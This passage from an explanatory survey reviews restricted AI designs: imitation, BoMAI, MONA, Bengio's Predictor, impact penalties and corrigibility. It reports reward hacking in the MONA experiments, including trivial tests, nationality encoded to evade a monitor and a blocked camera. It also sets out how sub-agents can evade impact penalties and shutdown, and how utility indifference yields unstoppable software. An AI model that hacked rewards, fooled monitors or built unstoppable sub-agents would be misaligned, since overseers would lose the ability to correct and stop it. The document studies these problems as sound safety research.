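However, the bound falls very slowly as p shrinks. With only two actions and 100 steps, w at one half and α at 0.01, the bound drops below 1, and so starts to rule anything out, only if p is less than about 10^−4,600. The true model also has up to a 2 per cent chance of dropping out of the serious set, in which case the bound does not apply. Lowering α reduces that chance but loosens the bound. The theorem is therefore a proof of principle and gives the firm no usable safety margin.

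The imitator may do much better in practice than its bound guarantees. Cohen and colleagues tried it on a simulated travel agency whose employee chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps, the imitator asked the employee for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. The task was easy in some respects, since most time steps involved no client and the imitator's half a million candidate models included the true one.

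The theorem also requires the designers to include a correct model of the demonstrator among the candidates, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic for a real person. The designers must set α well below the true model's prior weight, which they do not know. The bound on bad events also requires the world to respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Clients would break this condition if they treated the software worse than they treated the employee.

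An imitator does not search for anything better than what its demonstrator would do. It could give the firm many tireless copies of its engineer, but it would not try to design a bridge beyond his ability. It also needs continued access to him, though less over time.

### Planning only a short way ahead

Another way to restrict an agent is to give it no stake in the distant future. A reinforcement learner learns to choose actions that bring high reward. If it is capable enough, it normally has a reason to gain power, because power would let it control its own reward. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes an agent without that reason, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence).

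BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It tries to maximize reward only for the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves the room. BoMAI cannot affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then all the rewards for the episode have arrived. It would therefore gain no reward from taking over the world or from planting a helper to act on its behalf after the operator left.

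BoMAI learns from a human mentor, who takes control for whole episodes. It is more likely to call on the mentor when it expects to learn more from them. Because BoMAI begins with finite uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability that it calls on the mentor goes to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor. Given an extra assumption, which they test empirically, they also prove that it eventually believes its effects on the outside world make no difference to its reward.

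The word "eventually" matters because BoMAI might spend some time with a false model of the world in which outside events affect its reward, and would then have a reason to influence them. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), the first paper on BoMAI, makes only informal claims about this earlier period. The proofs also assume that BoMAI's candidate models include the true environment, so it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. No computer could do this, and Cohen and colleagues offer the design as a guide for practical approximations.

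The room also rules out a lot of useful work. BoMAI could design a bridge while the operator watched, but it could not phone a mill or negotiate a price. It also could not learn within the episode whether the bridge stood up, so its reward would depend on how the design looked before anyone built it.

Google DeepMind has applied a similar idea to the training of existing language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, aim to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, changes what training rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a in situation s that maximizes

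r(s, a) + the expected total of later rewards

MONA favours the action that maximizes

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer rates each step highly in advance. Farquhar and colleagues note that this resembles Christiano's approval-directed agents. MONA combines a restriction on training with oversight from outside the agent.

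"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" proves that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its current situation and rewards, but not later ones. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control both. Training therefore gives a MONA agent no reason to set up a trick that would increase its later rewards, though it may still reward an action that merely looks good to the overseer.

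Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In one, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were correct, but was not told to rate how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA received less of the measured reward, but its code did better on thorough tests the researchers had held back.

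In another setting, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers designed the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The ordinary model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten version. For instance, it described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but cast doubt on the same finances when the applicant was English. The monitor rarely penalized this. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

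The last setting was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera's view with one box and collected the reward for both, while the MONA agent pushed in only one box, as intended.

The protection disappears if approval depends on actual results. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The model learned to influence the fixed copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. To prevent this, an overseer has to judge whether a step seems sensible without waiting to see whether it works.

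In an interview with MONA co-author David Lindner on the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan questioned how much the test-writing result shows. Trivial tests are correct, so a rater that scored only correctness would reward them as highly as thorough ones. Lindner replied that the rating model probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, and that the team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. He thinks such a rater is a reasonable stand-in for a human overseer who judges tests imperfectly but finds trivial ones odd. If so, MONA removes the reward for preparing a trick, but it still needs an overseer with at least a weak preference for honest work.

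Filan also raised an argument by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. To approve the first paragraph of a book, an overseer must imagine how the rest will go. An overseer who expects the book to sell well, but does not realize that it will be propaganda, rewards a harmful long-term plan by approving the paragraph. MONA cannot prevent this, because the overseer's mistake occurs within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method does not address single-step reward hacking, and argue only that such hacks are usually easier to detect. They also warn that a model may pursue bad plans for reasons unrelated to the rewards in this training.

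MONA keeps agents from learning good strategies that people don't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, that looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no human overseer would have approved of it beforehand. They still expect that MONA could exceed human performance and do better than imitation. They did not recommend training the systems of early 2025 with MONA, because those systems could do only limited harm.

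### Services in place of an agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questions whether anyone needs a highly capable general agent. He proposes comprehensive AI services, a collection of systems that each perform a bounded task and together could do everything people want from a general agent, including developing new services. The restriction is on the scope of each task, so a service may know a great deal about the world and still use that knowledge for a narrow purpose. Drexler's example is a translation system that is safe and potentially superintelligent.

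Under this scheme, the firm would split the work on a bridge among several services instead of giving it all to one agent. One service would propose layouts, another would estimate loads, and a third would list steel suppliers with their prices and risks. Engineers would choose among the options. Drexler argues that high-level design work naturally divides into tasks like these, and that human guidance improves the process instead of slowing it down.

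Drexler argues that a system made of rational agents need not act as a single agent with its own goal. This challenges the idea that a capable system must supervise itself because it has to pursue a broad goal through many parts. Developers can limit the information and resources that a service receives, even if they cannot understand its inner workings. They can also have services compete with and check one another, and Drexler thinks collusion between them would be fragile and easy to disrupt.

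Drexler makes a similar argument about self-improvement. If AI systems automate AI research, a distributed development process can produce better systems without any agent rewriting itself. Self-modifying agents would become easier to build, but there would be less reason to build them.

Drexler's proposal offers a much weaker guarantee than the imitator or BoMAI. He gives reasons to expect that bounded services can remain bounded, but no theorem showing that they will, and he concedes that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour need further study. He also claims that services sacrifice neither efficiency nor generality, and that general agents offer "no compelling value". This is a claim about engineering and the market, and the results of Yuan and colleagues suggest that it may fail for work whose steps depend closely on one another.

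### A predictor without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a more radical separation between intelligence and agency. Their Scientist AI would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals. They recognize that agency might still emerge. The system's answers would influence the people who used them, so it could use those answers to pursue any goals it had. They do not expect this to happen, but call for more research.

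*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal version of the argument. Its Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed body of data. The target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability obtained by starting with a broad set of hypotheses and reweighting them by how well they explain the data.

The data distinguish facts from claims. If a mill certifies its steel, the data record the claim and its date, and whether the steel is sound is a separate hypothesis. The Predictor can then give that hypothesis a low probability, even if the data contain thousands of similar claims. Bengio and colleagues also want to avoid imitating the people who wrote the data. A language model trained to continue human text may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, whereas the Predictor should treat expressions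 of those drives as evidence about the people who wrote them.

Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning it never favours a Predictor because of what its answers would cause. The Predictor may forecast the effects of publishing its own forecast, but training does not reward any version of it for bringing about a particular effect. Finally, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much each answer would increase the risk of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

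Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would raise the risk of the harm by more than a set amount. Their main theorem states that, at any point in training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

The proof groups the possible Predictors by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the target. R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this fraction within a group. For example, if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof then applies these limits to each group and adds up the results, which is simple if we accept that C and R are small.

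Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They imagine the Predictor as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, each over 100 critical turns of conversation. If 1 per cent of Predictors made the necessary error on any one turn, and the errors were independent, only a fraction of 10^−20,000 would make all 10,000. They present the figure as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. But a real system's errors might be far from independent, because one mistaken belief, such as that a certain kind of flattery is harmless, could produce thousands of errors in the same direction.

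They expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training has no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors. Researchers cannot compute either number directly in practice. They could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses, but failing to find them would not prove the claim.

The theorem limits the chance of a dangerous Predictor, whatever the source of the danger, including a learned optimizer. It does not rule out agency, since it would allow an agent inside the Predictor that did no serious harm. Bengio and colleagues address agency more directly in an example about steering. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the Predictor's published forecast influences the direction. The situation is symmetric about 0, so a consequence-invariant Predictor must treat mirror images alike. It therefore can't push the number towards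 5 from both sides, as an agent that wanted 5 would, but it could still push the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. They also prove that the exact Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant, but concede that an imperfect Predictor need not be.

The guarantee also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or several Predictors interacting, and it assumes that the data contain enough information to recognize the relevant hazards. It requires the guardrail to be adequate over a whole series of answers, since many individually acceptable answers could add up to a large risk. Bengio and colleagues specify what the process for separating facts from claims must achieve, but they do not provide a finished algorithm for it.

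The Predictor is trained without reinforcement learning from the effects of its answers, and it withholds some answers that would be useful. The design also calls for training it from scratch instead of starting with an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor could in principle retain all the predictive power of a language model, but they have not tested this.

### Building an agent from restricted parts

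Restricted systems may be safe on their own and still work well as components of an unrestricted agent. A programmer with access to a good predictor could write a short loop that lists possible actions, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve a goal, takes the best one and repeats. The whole program would then have a goal, even though the predictor has none. If the firm built such a loop to minimize the cost of steel, it would buy from the forger whenever the forger was cheapest.

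The popularity of coding agents, which are largely language models inside loops that let them act, seems to weaken Drexler's argument that general agents offer little extra value. He acknowledges that advanced services could make dangerous agents easier to build and could empower malicious users. He replies that such agents would arrive in a world that already had very capable services, which could help people defend themselves. Whether this would work depends on who has the best services and whether defence is easier than attack.

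Bengio and colleagues accept that users will want agents, and propose to make the agency explicit. The Predictor has no goals, while a separate program, called a scaffold, receives the goal and proposes actions. People can read and audit this program, unlike a goal hidden in a neural network. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a scaffold proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor forecasts the consequences, and the system installs the patch only if the predicted risks are below preset thresholds. The firm's loop could use the same check to reject any supplier with a substantial chance of forged certificates.

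This kind of agent has internal oversight, and the restriction on the Predictor adds a reason to trust it as the judge. Demski and Garrabrant worried that an internal overseer might have goals of its own or lose to a smarter part of the agent. A Predictor without goals would address the first worry, but a very capable planner in the scaffold might still find actions whose dangers the Predictor underestimates.

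*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) gives reasons to doubt this kind of check. It describes a theorem that implies even a more powerful Scientist AI may miss some dangerous outputs of a weaker AI. It also argues that some actions can be judged only by carrying them out, which would imply that a good judge has to be an agent. However, an overseer that carried out dangerous actions to test them would provide little protection. A guardrail can instead refuse any action it cannot assess, although this would block some harmless ones.

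Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of complete agents to future work, so their theorem covers the Predictor but not the loop around it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that anyone will keep the guardrail. A firm under pressure to cut costs could raise the risk threshold or delete the check. The Predictor would still give honest answers, but the program would ignore its warnings.

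## Whether restrictions on an agent bind the sub-agents it builds

If the construction firm deletes its guardrail, people have removed the restriction. A restricted agent might also escape its limits without human help by building another agent that lacks them. Doing so might not break any rule, because many restrictions apply only to the agent the designers had in mind.

In *The subagent problem is really hard*, Armstrong describes several restrictions that an agent could escape by building a sub-agent. An AI told to achieve a goal within a fixed number of processor cycles could spend some of them creating a sub-agent with the same goal and no limit on cycles. A cap on energy fails in the same way. Limited ambition may not help either. A satisficer, which aims only for a good enough result, can get one by building a maximizer, which aims for the best possible result. An oracle that answers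 questions from inside a sealed computer can stay there while planning to create an unsealed copy of itself.

Armstrong thinks this also makes it hard to switch an AI off. Installing an off button is trivial, and he believes designers can motivate an AI to let people press it. But by the time they do, its sub-agents may be doing its work, and an AI willing to shut itself down has no particular reason to shut them down too.

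This argument assumes that the agent can build something about as capable as itself. One commenter replied that humans are very powerful minds and still can't do this. Another suggested denying an AI access to its own source code, but the reply was that an AI might learn about itself by watching how it runs, and that a world with one AI will also contain plenty of tools for building others. This reply looks stronger now that coding agents routinely start fresh copies of themselves. The permissions these copies inherit protect the firm if its steel-buying helper launches a copy through the firm's own system, but not if the helper rents a server elsewhere and starts a copy there.

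### A penalty for changing one's own power

Armstrong's argument is easiest to check against a restriction with an exact definition, such as an impact penalty, which lowers an agent's reward when the agent changes the world, or its own power over the world, more than a baseline would. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes a version called attainable utility preservation. The paper starts from the fact that designers often specify the wrong reward. Designers can correct the reward later, but that is too late if a factory robot has already broken expensive equipment.

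An action with large side effects usually changes how well an agent could pursue many other goals. Spilling paint, for example, hinders every goal that requires a clean floor. Turner and colleagues therefore give the agent a set of auxiliary rewards and charge it for changing its ability to earn them. Let Q_i(s, a) be the total reward the agent could expect if it took action a in situation s and then pursued auxiliary reward i as well as possible. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing for one turn. The penalty is the sum, over all the auxiliary rewards, of the absolute differences:

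PENALTY(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximizes its main reward R minus a scaled version of this penalty:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

A larger λ makes the agent more cautious, and SCALE stops the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

The method worked well in some simple grid worlds. In one, an agent could irreversibly push a crate into a corner on the way to its goal, and five randomly generated auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent this.

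The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses because, as Turner and colleagues explain, a penalty for losses alone would not discourage an agent from hiding from its operators to avoid shutdown. An agent that hid would remain able to earn every auxiliary reward, which is a gain compared with being switched off.

### Building a sub-agent without paying the penalty

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) describes a way around this penalty. An agent, A, lives in a grid and can move one square per turn, do nothing, or handle objects in the eight squares around it. Parts for a second robot lie beside it. A's main reward is 1 when a robot first reaches a blue button. The only auxiliary reward is 1 when a robot first reaches a red button, which is eight moves from A. The red button matters only because the ability to reach it stands in for power.

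Rewards shrink with delay, so a reward n turns away is worth γ^n, where γ is slightly less than 1. If γ is 0.9 and A does nothing for a turn before heading for the red button, it arrives after nine turns, which is worth 0.9^9, or about 0.387. If A takes a step towards the button instead, it arrives after eight turns, which is worth about 0.430. The penalty before scaling is therefore 0.043 for a step towards the button and 0.039 for a step away.

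Now suppose A stays where it is and starts to assemble the second robot, leaving off its legs. Each step of the assembly takes one turn and leaves A eight moves from the red button, exactly as doing nothing would. The penalty is

|γ^9 − γ^9| = 0

A then programs the robot to stay idle if A heads for the red button, and otherwise to act without restriction. Programming also takes time without moving A, so it incurs no penalty. Finally, A attaches the legs and switches the robot on. The formula calculates the penalty for this step as if A will now head for the red button. The robot would then stay idle and A would arrive after nine turns, so the penalty is zero again.

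From then on, A does nothing. The penalty compares A's action with doing nothing, so its two terms are equal and it stays at zero whatever the robot does. The robot can go straight to the blue button and earn A's reward. Armstrong's simplest program has the robot wait for two turns before acting without restriction. In more complicated settings, A would have to program the robot to help or hinder A just enough to keep the two terms equal.

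An earlier example, in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, shows the gain in power more clearly. A long corridor has alcoves along one side, and any robot that enters one permanently gains the ability to teleport. An impact penalty makes A zigzag down the corridor so that it never gets closer to an alcove. But A can also build a sub-agent, which walks into the nearest alcove and teleports to the blue button. A has a reason to do this whenever walking down the corridor itself would take at least three turns longer than building the sub-agent.

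### Which versions of the penalty fail

The result depends partly on the baseline, the situation the penalty compares the agent's action with. The version above uses a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing on that turn. Turner and colleagues chose it because the alternatives have their own problems. A starting-state baseline penalizes changes that would have happened anyway, such as a clock's hands moving. An inaction baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. Under that baseline, a robot rewarded for saving a vase from disposal might collect the reward and then throw the vase away.

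The stepwise baseline can also miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent has two turns to disable its off switch. Disabling it on the first turn seems to gain the agent little, because it could do nothing now and still disable the switch on the next turn. Turner and colleagues address this with rollouts, which compare what would happen several turns later if the agent acted now or did nothing now, and then did nothing in the meantime.

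Rollouts help against sub-agents only if they assume the behaviour that the agent, A, will actually follow. If a rollout assumes some other behaviour, A can program its sub-agent to protect A's auxiliary reward while A behaves that way, and to act without that restriction otherwise. A rollout that assumes inaction is harder to exploit, because A actually plans to do nothing and the sub-agent cannot distinguish the assumed inaction from the real one. Armstrong treats this version as an inaction baseline that starts when the sub-agent comes into existence.

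An inaction baseline closes only part of the gap. If it penalizes only gains in power, A must stay at least eight moves from the red button and take a long detour to the blue one. A sub-agent can take the short route past the red button, because the penalty depends on how quickly A could get the red button pressed, and A is still eight moves away.

However, this works only if A cannot command the sub-agent. Suppose the sub-agent is beside the red button and would obey A's order to go south. A could then get the button pressed in one turn, and the penalty would jump to 0.9 − 0.9^8, or about 0.47. The penalty therefore gives A a reason to build a sub-agent that it cannot control. The sub-agent still can't press the red button itself, because A could then get its auxiliary reward just by waiting. But it can gain the power to press the button, which the penalty was supposed to stop A from gaining.

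A penalty for losses of power is harder to evade through a sub-agent. If agent A gives its only legs to a sub-agent that will not obey it, A can no longer get the red button pressed, so it incurs the penalty. To avoid a penalty on both gains and losses, A needs a sub-agent that obeys it, but slowly enough that A gains no power.

| Baseline | Penalty for gains in power | Penalty for losses of power | Penalty for both |
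|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction | A can evade it completely | A can evade it completely | A can evade it completely |
| Inaction | The sub-agent can gain power but cannot freely use it | A cannot use a sub-agent to evade it | A can evade it in some cases, with a partly obedient sub-agent |

These results come from small examples, and a real agent might face thousands of auxiliary rewards. Armstrong replies that a powerful agent would also have many more actions to choose from, and would only have to reduce the penalty, not eliminate it. He also considers relative reachability, a measure by Victoria Krakovna and her colleagues that penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach. He thinks sub-agents do much less damage to the version of this measure with an inaction baseline, because its purpose is to prevent losses.

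In a comment on the teleporter example, Turner called this problem the main open challenge in measuring impact, because an agent can make the formal measure of its power diverge from its actual power. He still thought a clean definition of an agent's power was possible. Another commenter suspected a robust measure would need something like society's rules of accountability, which decide, for example, whether parents are responsible for a vase their child breaks. Turner disagreed and said simple measures already worked in complex environments.

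One possible repair is to penalize gains in the agent's ability to earn its main reward. A sub-agent that brought the blue button within reach would then increase the penalty, because it would make that reward easier to earn. But the same penalty would discourage the agent from making ordinary progress, and it would no longer protect things unrelated to the main reward, such as vases. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out more basic limitations of the original method, which offers no principled way to choose λ and no formal guarantee about how often the agent will violate a safety requirement.

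### Removing the reason to build a sub-agent

In his 2016 analysis, Armstrong suggests four ways to control sub-agents:

1. Prevent their existence, by requiring the AI's effects on the world to be undetectable or to disrupt nothing.
2. Prevent their creation, by limiting the AI's outputs to a specific set.
3. Prevent their influence, by detecting when something the AI has made is becoming important.
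4. Prevent their independence, by keeping them aligned with the original agent, so that an order to shut down reaches all of them.

Limiting outputs is the easiest of these to apply. If the firm's helper can only return the name of an approved mill, it cannot write a program, but it cannot do anything else either. Armstrong considers influence and independence particularly difficult, because a formal definition of importance has to match what people mean by it, and nobody has a good definition of an order to shut down. The red button shows the difficulty with influence, because the penalty measures what A can do, but the sub-agent gains the power.

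A commenter, Alex Mennen, suspected that it would be much harder to stop a superintelligence from creating sub-agents than to design controls that it has no incentive to subvert with sub-agents. Armstrong agreed. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives a reason for this view. If an agent has a motive to escape correction, penalizing it for building agents without off switches encourages it to search for something the penalty doesn't cover. The paper argues that building a system that runs such a search is already a mistake, even if the programmers expect the search to fail.

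Some restricted designs, such as BoMAI in its sealed room, remove the agent's incentive to escape. But an agent without that incentive may still build a dangerous sub-agent because a safe one would take longer to build.

### Sub-agents that people can still stop

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it or switch it off. One requirement is that the agent preserves the programmers' ability to do this as it builds other systems, so it may create new agents only if they are corrigible too. To study this, they consider an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and should neither prevent nor cause the press. It should build only sub-agents and successors that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

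They then test a promising solution called utility indifference, which aims to make the agent indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. Let U_N measure success at the normal goal and U_S measure success at shutting down. The agent maximizes U_N if nobody presses the button, and U_S + f if somebody does. The adjustment f for each action is

f = (expected U_N without a press) − (expected U_S with a press)

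This removes the agent's direct incentive to sacrifice utility to change the probability that the button is pressed, but it also removes any reason to make sub-agents stoppable. Suppose the agent is writing software to control the firm's cranes. Software that can halt the cranes safely takes longer to write, so it scores 99 on U_N, while software with no stop function scores 100. If someone presses the button, U_S is 0 if the cranes stop and −1,000 if they keep swinging.

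The stoppable software is worth 99 without a press and 0 + (99 − 0) = 99 with one. The unstoppable software is worth 100 without a press and −1,000 + (100 + 1,000) = 100 with one, so the agent writes the unstoppable software. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the saving and however great the harm, because f fully offsets the harm in the agent's calculation.

An agent required to keep its sub-agents stoppable must also pursue its normal goal when it isn't being shut down. These requirements can conflict, since a stop function usually makes the goal somewhat harder to achieve. Designers can't simply tell the agent to preserve shutdown above all else, because it might then use enormous resources repeatedly checking its sub-agents. They also have to decide what shutting down means. If the agent is building a bridge, for example, halting every crane at once could endanger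 people nearby, while dismantling the half-finished bridge would require parts of the agent to keep working.

The more recent *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) extends correction to everything an agent creates. The agent can refuse a correction without penalty, so it has no reason to try to prevent one. Its reward for each action is the value it predicts the action would have if it refused all corrections, plus a small bonus for accepting them. It therefore acts as it otherwise would, but accepts corrections. To cover sub-agents, Hudson also lets the agent refuse corrections on their behalf, which removes its reason to avoid building correctable ones. The agent is then penalized for creating an agent that lacks these properties, by more than it could ever gain.

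Hudson's result for sub-agents assumes a known list of the actions that create incorrigible agents. He leaves a full definition to others, but suggests that in the short term the list could consist of actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That list would not cover an orchestrator that prompts an existing model with a harmful goal, nor would it cover simpler devices. Armstrong points out that an agent's sub-agent could be a boulder that rolls past a red button, since the laws of physics determine the boulder's path just as a program determines a robot's.

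*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) avoids this issue by focusing on agents that do not try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances, setting aside whether they repair and preserve safety measures. An agent could meet this narrower condition and still leave sub-agents running after it shuts down.

### Holtman's car factory

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, claims to satisfy all five requirements that Soares and colleagues set. His agent runs a simulated car factory and can make ten cars per turn. It earns 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to end petrol production, and loses 2 for each one after that. Electric cars always earn 1. The agent can also divert some production into lobbying people to press the button earlier or later.

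In one experiment, the agent can build a second petrol-car line under the control of a sub-agent. A line that obeys a stop signal costs the same as one that doesn't. Holtman compares four designs:

| Design | Second line | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| No correction for the button press | Stoppable | Yes |
| Full correction | Either kind | No |
| Full correction and a minimum standard for shutdown | Stoppable | No |
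| 90 per cent of the correction | Stoppable | A weak incentive |

The correction resembles utility indifference. When people press the button, the agent receives credit for the normal reward it would otherwise have earned. Before that, it behaves roughly as if nobody will ever press the button, so it is indifferent to whether the second line can stop. The uncorrected agent is not indifferent, because it expects to lose money on petrol cars after the press, but that expected loss is also why it lobbies to delay the press.

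Holtman's minimum standard keeps the useful part of this concern. It subtracts 10,000 from the agent's score for every turn in which an agent with the shutdown goals could not score at least 5 in total from then on. After the button press, a production line that can't be stopped would lose 20 per turn, while the main factory could earn at most 10 from electric cars, so the agent avoids the penalty by building a line that can be stopped.

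This protection depends on what the shutdown goals penalize. Suppose they penalize finished petrol cars, but the sub-agent's production line makes only petrol engines. The line then incurs no penalty even if it never stops, so these goals give none of the four designs an incentive to make it stoppable. Designers could penalize engines too, but then they would also need to cover pistons, or a factory that makes engine-building machines.

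Holtman considers penalizing every unstoppable sub-agent that the agent creates, which would require definitions of "sub-agent" and "stopped" with as few loopholes as possible. He illustrates the difficulty with an agent that subsidizes a hobby club where people build petrol engines for fun. The agent could stop the subsidy after the stop button is pressed, but it is unclear whether it should also disband the club or prevent the members from starting another with their own money. He also suggests that society make components with built-in stop functions cheaper than those without, so that an agent would choose them to save money.

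In his proof, Holtman assumes that capable agents will, for reasons of their own, avoid building unstoppable sub-agents. His claim to meet the fourth requirement therefore depends on a prediction about agents' behavior, although he welcomes additional safeguards.

### The agent's own reasons to keep control

Holtman makes this prediction because an agent in an unpredictable world doesn't know exactly which subgoals it will need to pursue later. A sub-agent it can stop or redirect is more useful than one it can't, so in most situations the agent should be willing to give something up for that control. The firm's agent, for example, would want to be able to redirect its steel-buying helper if the bridge design changed.

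This is a good reason to expect some internal oversight in any capable agent that delegates. But an agent may keep control of a sub-agent without using it as people want. Holtman's factory agent might install a stop switch on the engine line so that it could change what the line made. If people pressed their shutdown button, the switch would work, but the agent's shutdown goals would give it no reason to use the switch. Similarly, if the firm's agent cared only about cost, it would keep the helper that found the forger.

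Another problem arises when people change the agent's goals. Armstrong notes that a corrigible agent wants its sub-agents to serve the goals it has now, and has no present desire to make them obey its future preferences. If the firm discovered the forgeries and told its agent to put safety before cost, sub-agents it had built earlier might keep buying the cheapest steel. The agent might have kept the ability to redirect them, as Holtman expects, but only if that had seemed useful under its old goals.

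The incentive to keep control can also disappear. If A is penalized for gaining power, it does better with a sub-agent that ignores its orders, because an obedient one would count towards A's power. A designer who added this penalty as a precaution could therefore weaken the agent's natural incentive to oversee its sub-agents.

People who favour restriction therefore need limits that either cover whatever the agent builds or leave it with no ability or no reason to build anything. A list of approved mills can meet this requirement for a helper whose only output is a name from the list, but a cap on the helper's own computing time can't. People who favour internal oversight can expect capable agents to supervise their sub-agents to some extent without being told to. They still have to make the agent apply its overseer's standards to those sub-agents, including any it built before the overseer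 corrected it.

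## Whether a restricted system can contain an unrestricted agent

In Armstrong's examples, an agent builds sub-agents in the world, so designers can hope to prevent them by limiting the agent's outputs. Those limits don't stop an agent from arising within the computation itself, through learning or simulation. Suppose the construction firm replaces its steel-buying helper with a predictor that only forecasts which supplier the staff engineer would choose. The predictor can't launch a program or rent a server. But if part of it has its own goal, and the firm buys from whichever supplier the predictor names, that part may have enough influence to achieve its goal.

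People who favour restriction have to show that an unrestricted agent will not arise inside a restricted system, or that it would be harmless if it did. Cohen and Hutter try to do this for imitation learners by answering six arguments from other researchers.

### Deciding what to think about

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that even a superintelligence that only answers questions needs goals. He was responding to proposals for such a system, called an "Oracle AI", whose supporters often said it would simply answer without wanting anything. Yudkowsky replied that it needs goals to decide how to think. It has to plan what knowledge to acquire, choose efficient ways to solve problems, and pick an answer from a vast number of possible responses. He also expected it to improve its own code. Almost no arrangement of a computer's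 memory would do all this, he argued, so some powerful optimization process, whether or not people call it a goal, has to find one that does.

Yudkowsky thinks people miss this because answering a question feels effortless. Someone who glances at a watch and says "7:30" does not seem to be pursuing anything. But the answer depends on a brain shaped by evolution, a watch the person chose to buy, and the skill of turning their head, which they learned as an infant.

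He considers a powerful optimizer without human values dangerous even if its only goal is to answer questions. It might, for example, fill the universe with tiny users who ask tiny, easy questions. He claims only that keeping an oracle to its intended job is a hard technical problem in itself, not that a safe oracle is impossible.

Cohen and Hutter turn this into an argument about imitation learners. Very good prediction sometimes requires deciding what to attend to, and those decisions must serve the goal of accuracy. Most goals are easiest to achieve with complete control over humanity, so the part that directs attention will recognize this and take control. Yudkowsky's post does not discuss imitating people, and it attributes the goal to the AI as a whole. Cohen and Hutter attribute it to a separate part, which makes the argument easier to examine because we can ask what that part would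 know. Their answer therefore doesn't address Yudkowsky's concern about a whole system that keeps rewriting itself.

### What the attention director could learn

Cohen and Hutter grant the argument's assumption of an attention director but deny that the director would try to take over. They note that control over humanity mostly helps with long-term goals, and making one accurate prediction is a short-term goal. Their main reply concerns what the director would believe.

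The director might have either of two models of its own choices. In Model N, a choice affects only the computation that produces the current prediction. In Model M, that computation runs on a computer on Earth, so a choice might also affect the outside world. Both models can include the detailed knowledge of Earth that the director needs to help predict people, but only Model M describes how the director's choices change Earth.

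Both models fit the director's past equally well, because its choices have never had a visible effect outside the computation before the prediction was finished. Later effects are irrelevant to the director, which aims only at accuracy. Cohen and Hutter then apply Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more belief. Model N is simpler because it leaves out a connection for which the director has no evidence, so the director will believe Model N. It will then have no reason to look for a way to influence the world, and so is unlikely to discover one.

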